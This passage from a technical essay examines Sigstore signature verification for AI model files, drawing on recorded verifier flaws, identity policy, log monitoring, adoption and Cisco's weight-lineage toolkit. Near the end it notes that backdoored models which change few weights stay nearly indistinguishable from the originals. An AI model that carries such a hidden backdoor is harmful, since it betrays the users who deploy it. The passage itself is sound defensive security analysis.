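Under the theorem with a log, either P released what C accepted, or the log contains evidence of the forgery. This guarantee depends on the second line. Without it, C accepts W\* while P can read every entry in Rekor and find nothing wrong. P might still find the false certificate elsewhere because, according to Sigstore's client specification, *Spec*, Fulcio also submits each certificate to a separate log. If P signs with a plain key, there is no certificate to find.

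Developers had made nearly the same mistake before. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Sigstore/Cosign package* lists one case from 2022, and OSV's *CVE-2024-53267* (2024) describes another in the Java client.

Several other flaws concern time. The specification requires that every certificate in the chain was valid when the signer signed. If certificate i is valid from aᵢ to bᵢ and the chain has k certificates, the signing time s must satisfy

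max(a₁, …, aₖ) ≤ s ≤ min(b₁, …, bₖ)

Clients have failed to enforce this in different ways:

- Version 2.0.0 of the Java client did not compare the log's time with the signer's certificate, as NVD's *CVE-2026-48791* records. A thief who had copied a one-time key from the signer's machine could keep using it after the certificate expired.
- For one bundle format, the JavaScript client took s from a field that the log's inclusion proof does not protect, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-48816* (2026). Whoever supplied the bundle could choose the time. The Python client had a similar flaw, described in GitLab's *CVE-2024-55655* (2024).
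- Cosign tested the issuing certificates at the start of the signer's certificate instead of at s. If the issuing certificate expired at 12:00 and the signer's ran from 11:55 to 12:05, Cosign accepted a signature made at 12:03. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-24122* notes that this affected only private certificate systems, not public Sigstore.
- The Go client ignored the expiry date of a long-lived key used without a certificate (OSV's *CVE-2026-54787* (2026)).

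Cosign could also report "Verified OK" for an attestation of the wrong type, as OSV's *GHSA-w6c6-c85g-mmv6* (2026) explains. For newer bundles, Cosign didn't compare types unless the user turned on an extra option. A pipeline that relied on the type could have mistaken P's signed report of a failed test for a different kind of statement.

Gitsign, a Sigstore tool for signing changes to source code, checked each signature against a re-encoded copy of the change instead of the stored bytes. According to OSV's *GHSA-7rmh-48mx-2vwc* (2026), an attacker could therefore attach someone's genuine signature to different content. GCVE's *CVE-2026-44310* (2026) records another flaw, in which gitsign crashed on a malformed signature but returned the exit code for success. Version 1.0 of the model-signing tool had a similar fault.

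The table matches the flaws of 2026 to the nine-step checklist for C's verifier.

| Missing or faulty check | Step | Client and first fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| The issuing certificate was valid at the time of signing | 2 | Cosign 3.0.5 |
| The log entry belongs to this signature | 5 | Cosign 2.6.2 and 3.0.4 |
| The signing time falls within the certificate's validity | 5 | Java client 2.1.0 |
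| The signing time comes from a protected source | 5 | JavaScript client 3.1.1 |
| The long-lived key had not expired | 5 | Go client 1.2.1 |
| The statement has the expected type | 6 | Cosign 2.6.3 and 3.0.6 |
| The signature covers the bytes that the user receives | 7 | Gitsign 0.16.0 |
| A failure stops the process | 9 | Gitsign |

Most of these flaws helped only an attacker who already had a signing key or controlled an account. The type-confusion and re-encoding flaws required neither, because the attacker could reuse a genuine signature.

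DepScope's *model-signing*, an automated report on the OMS library, lists no known vulnerabilities in version 1.1.1. That is weak evidence of correctness, because flaws become known when people look for them, and far more people use and examine Cosign than this library.

### Tying the code to the proof

One way to close the gap between protocol and program is to prove the program itself correct. The programmer writes down a contract for the verifier and proves that it holds on every path through the code. For C's verifier, with F for the downloaded files, the contract might be:

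```
If verify returns "accept", then for some key K, signature σ and time s:
  a trusted CA certified K for P, and every certificate was valid at s
  σ is a valid signature under K on a statement of type "release"
  the log contains an entry with σ, K and the statement's digest
  the statement lists exactly the files in F, with their digests
```

The flawed version of Cosign could not satisfy the third condition, because nothing in the code connected the log entry to σ. An attempted proof would have failed at that condition, as the one for Needham–Schroeder failed at Lowe's attack.

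However, if the programmer forgets to include the third condition, the flawed code satisfies the contract. The proof also usually assumes that the compiler and operating system are correct, and it does not cover the program that calls the verifier. In gitsign, the fault was in the code that prepared the bytes for the signature check, so the check itself could work correctly. The contract also does not cover errors in a program that ignores the verifier's result or returns the wrong exit code.

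In model extraction, a tool translates existing code into rules like those for P's release, which Tamarin or ProVerif then analyses. Given version 2.0.0 of the Java client, such a tool would produce an Accept rule with no condition on the signing time. If the model also included key theft, the prover could find a trace in which a thief uses an old key. Developers could repeat the extraction after every change, which matters here because an update removed a check that earlier versions performed.

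The extracted model is only as faithful as the translation. Protocol models represent a message as a single expression with one meaning, but the gitsign flaw arose because two programs read the same malformed bytes differently. A translation that represented those bytes as one expression would hide the flaw.

Conformance tests take the least effort. They consist of a shared set of good and bad bundles, each labeled with the correct verdict, which every client must reproduce. Sigstore has such a set, and it included a test for the check that the Java client lost. According to Corgea's *Sigstore Java has a vulnerability with bundle verification of integratedTime*, that test "was built incorrectly". The advisory does not explain the mistake, but such tests are easy to get wrong. If a bundle meant to have a late timestamp also has a broken signature, a client that never checks the time will still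 reject it and pass the test.

Each bad bundle should therefore fail exactly one check. Developers can also delete a verifier's checks one at a time and confirm that at least one test fails each time. The Java developers accidentally deleted a check and still released version 2.0.0 without it.

Even well-built tests cover only cases that somebody thought of. The JavaScript flaw affected only entries in one bundle format that had an inclusion proof but no signed time. Nine checks, three formats and two sources of time already give 54 combinations. A proof covers all of them, but only for the code and properties it includes.

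### The identity that C expects

A correct verifier still needs a policy, and Sigstore's specification leaves much of that policy to the user. The policy determines which identities and Sigstore services to trust, how many timestamps to require, whether the signature must be in a log and how to check for revocation. Two correct clients with different policies can therefore return different results for the same bundle.

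The expected identity matters most. Suppose P signs its releases through an automated workflow in the GitHub account `example-lab`. An attacker opens the account `example-lab-models`, uploads altered weights W\* and signs them from a workflow there. Fulcio honestly issues a certificate for `example-lab-models`, and the log records the signature. The theorem about authenticity holds, but what it establishes is that `example-lab-models` released W\*. C's policy decides whether that helps:

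| What C requires | P's release | The look-alike's release |
|---|---|---|
| Any valid Sigstore signature | Accept | Accept |
| The account named on the download page | Accept | Accept |
| An account whose name begins with `example-lab` | Accept | Accept |
| The account that signed C's first download | Accept if that download came from P | Accept if that download came from the look-alike |
| Exactly `example-lab`, with GitHub as the identity provider | Accept | Reject |

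The second row describes a user who took the expected name from the repository page of the imitation Privacy Filter. The third row describes a programming mistake that is easy to make because clients let users specify identities as text patterns. In Debian's *verification.md*, a copy of the Go client's documentation, the sample pattern ends with a slash after the repository's name. Without that slash, the pattern would also match any repository whose name starts with the same text.

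The designers of these tools have tried to make the identity hard to forget. In the Go client, a programmer can skip the identity check only by choosing an option named `WithoutIdentitiesUnsafe`. In Sigstore's *Verifying Signatures*, the commands for checking an account's signature name both the account and its identity provider. Sigstore also offers users the mnemonic "III", which stands for "instance", "identity provider" and "identities". The instance is the Sigstore service that issued the certificate.

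None of this gives C the right name. The specification leaves policies to be distributed through other channels. PyPI's *security model*, which covers Python's main package site, suggests remembering the identity that signed the first release. If `pypa/sampleproject` signed that release and `pypa/evil-sampleproject` signs the next, the user's software can detect the change. The first release is still unprotected, as it is when a user keeps a key from the first download, and the software also raises a false alarm when a publisher legitimately moves to another account. A company can keep one reviewed list of publishers and their exact identities so that the choice isn't left to each user.

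### Who watches the log

For *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), Kalu, Chen and colleagues interviewed 17 security practitioners from 13 companies about Sigstore. Thirteen of them worked at organizations that used it. They valued how easy it made signing, and several were glad to be rid of long-lived keys.

The log, Rekor, was less popular. Eight interviewees used it, three of them only in a pilot. Six described problems with it. Five found a public log unsuitable for private work, and three had trouble using it on systems without an internet connection. One said their company had not adopted Rekor because it could not check entries offline. A bundle that includes the log's proof allows offline verification, but watching for new entries still requires a connection to the log.

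Kalu and colleagues report "very little mention" of monitoring or witnesses in their interviews. They suggest that practitioners may not yet use these parts of the system or may not recognize their importance. Only one interviewee complained about the effort of monitoring, but since the subject rarely came up, this doesn't show that the others found it easy.

Interviewees who don't mention monitoring the log may still do it, and 17 people are too few for a reliable percentage. A follow-up survey produced only seven usable responses in five months. But the sample should have favoured people who monitor, because the researchers recruited experts partly through people who help to run in-toto, and some interviewees had contributed to Sigstore. If these users seldom think about the log, the average publisher of a model probably thinks about it even less, and the evidence of forgery that the theorem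 with a log guarantees would probably go unread.

### How many models have signatures

Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification* acknowledges that if projects sign and nobody verifies, "we are no closer to our goal". OpenSSF recommends checking a model when it reaches a hub, when someone selects it for an application, and when it becomes an input to another model.

The evidence on how often anyone checks model signatures is indirect. DepScope gives an undated count of 1,584 weekly downloads for version 1.1.1 (October 2025) of the model-signing library. That is about 6,900 a month, roughly a thousandth of the downloads of diffusers, a library for running image generators. The comparison is crude because one installation can check thousands of models, and companies may use other tools or their own copies. In a talk on 6 October 2026, Sun and Evans (2026) of Dell named unsigned models as one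 of four gaps they had found while building a system to record how models are made.

None of this shows what share of models are signed or which publishers sign them. A census could measure both, since the Hugging Face scan that found the hidden Windows programs covered more than three million repositories. It should report three numbers: repositories with a signature file, those whose signature verifies, and those whose signature verifies under the identity that users should expect from that publisher. C can confirm that a release is genuine only by checking the signature against that expected identity.

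A random sample would be enough to estimate the share of repositories with signatures. If the true share were 1%, a sample of 10,000 would usually give an estimate within 0.2 percentage points of it. Weighting the result by downloads would also help, because a few popular models account for much of the use.

OpenSSF proposes that model hubs act as the identity provider, sign each model at upload, record the signature in Sigstore's log and show users a "signed" status. Signatures could then become common without any effort by publishers, and access controls would stop outsiders from signing for an organization.

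However, P's signing key would no longer be separate from the hub. An intruder who controlled H's login system could obtain certificates in P's name, and the log would be the only protection left. The status also would not expose a look-alike, so C would still have to compare the name.

### Advice for models without a signature

In their joint guidance of October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to record a model's integrity as an open risk if the model has no signature. Help Net Security quotes their principle as "establish provenance before behavior", meaning that a company should find out which file it has before testing what the file does. Microsoft and NVIDIA also recommend watching for changes to the repositories that distribute a model, and keeping controls such as output filters and access restrictions around it.

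This order makes sense because a test result applies only to the file tested. A company that uses an unsigned model should therefore keep the model's digest with the test results and refuse any copy whose digest differs. The company can also limit the damage from a hidden backdoor by denying the model access to passwords and to tools that run commands.

### Comparing the weights themselves

Cisco's Model Provenance Kit looks for evidence of origin in the weights. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* describes how it decides whether two models share an ancestor:

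1. It compares their configurations. If the architectures are identical, it classifies the models as related without loading the weights.
2. Otherwise, it computes five measures from the weights. They include the geometry of the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent pieces of text) and a direct comparison of weights in corresponding layers.
3. It combines these measures into a score between 0 and 1. In Cisco's test, a score of 0.70 or more counted as a match.

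Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models, and the kit classified 96.4% of the pairs correctly. The reported precision and recall correspond to three missed relationships and one false match. The kit recognized every ordinary fine-tuned or quantized copy. The four errors involved extreme changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with 4 layers.

The false-match rate matters when a user compares one model with many. The kit comes with fingerprints of about 150 base models. At a rate of one false match per 56 unrelated pairs, comparing an unrelated model with all 150 would give 2.7 false matches on average. Cisco chose difficult pairs for its test, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower.

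The shortcut in the first step is harder to justify. Two companies can independently train models with the same architecture, and anyone can copy a configuration file, so a cautious user would always compare the weights. The fake Qwen2 repository contained no real weights, but the kit could have classified it as related to Qwen2 if its configuration had matched the genuine model's.

The kit is also meant to recognize a model despite changes, whereas a signature check fails if one bit of a file has changed. The cosine similarity between two models' weights is 1 if the models are identical and about 0 if they were trained independently. If an attacker replaces a fraction f of the weights with unrelated numbers of similar size, the similarity between the old and new weights becomes roughly 1 − f. BadEngram changed about 0.02% of a model's parameters, which would leave a similarity of about 0.9998.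 The kit should also correctly recognize ProjectDiscovery's backdoored model as a relative of Qwen.

There is also no counterpart to ε(hash), which bounds what a determined attacker can achieve. Cisco's accuracy figures describe the pairs in its test, and none of the reported test cases involves a developer who deliberately disguises a model's weights to hide their origin.

The kit is more useful for checking a converter's claim. If Cisco's database includes P's model, C can compare Q's compressed copy with the stored fingerprint instead of downloading the original and repeating the conversion. A low score would be good reason to doubt Q's claim, but a high score would not show that Q left the model's behaviour unchanged.
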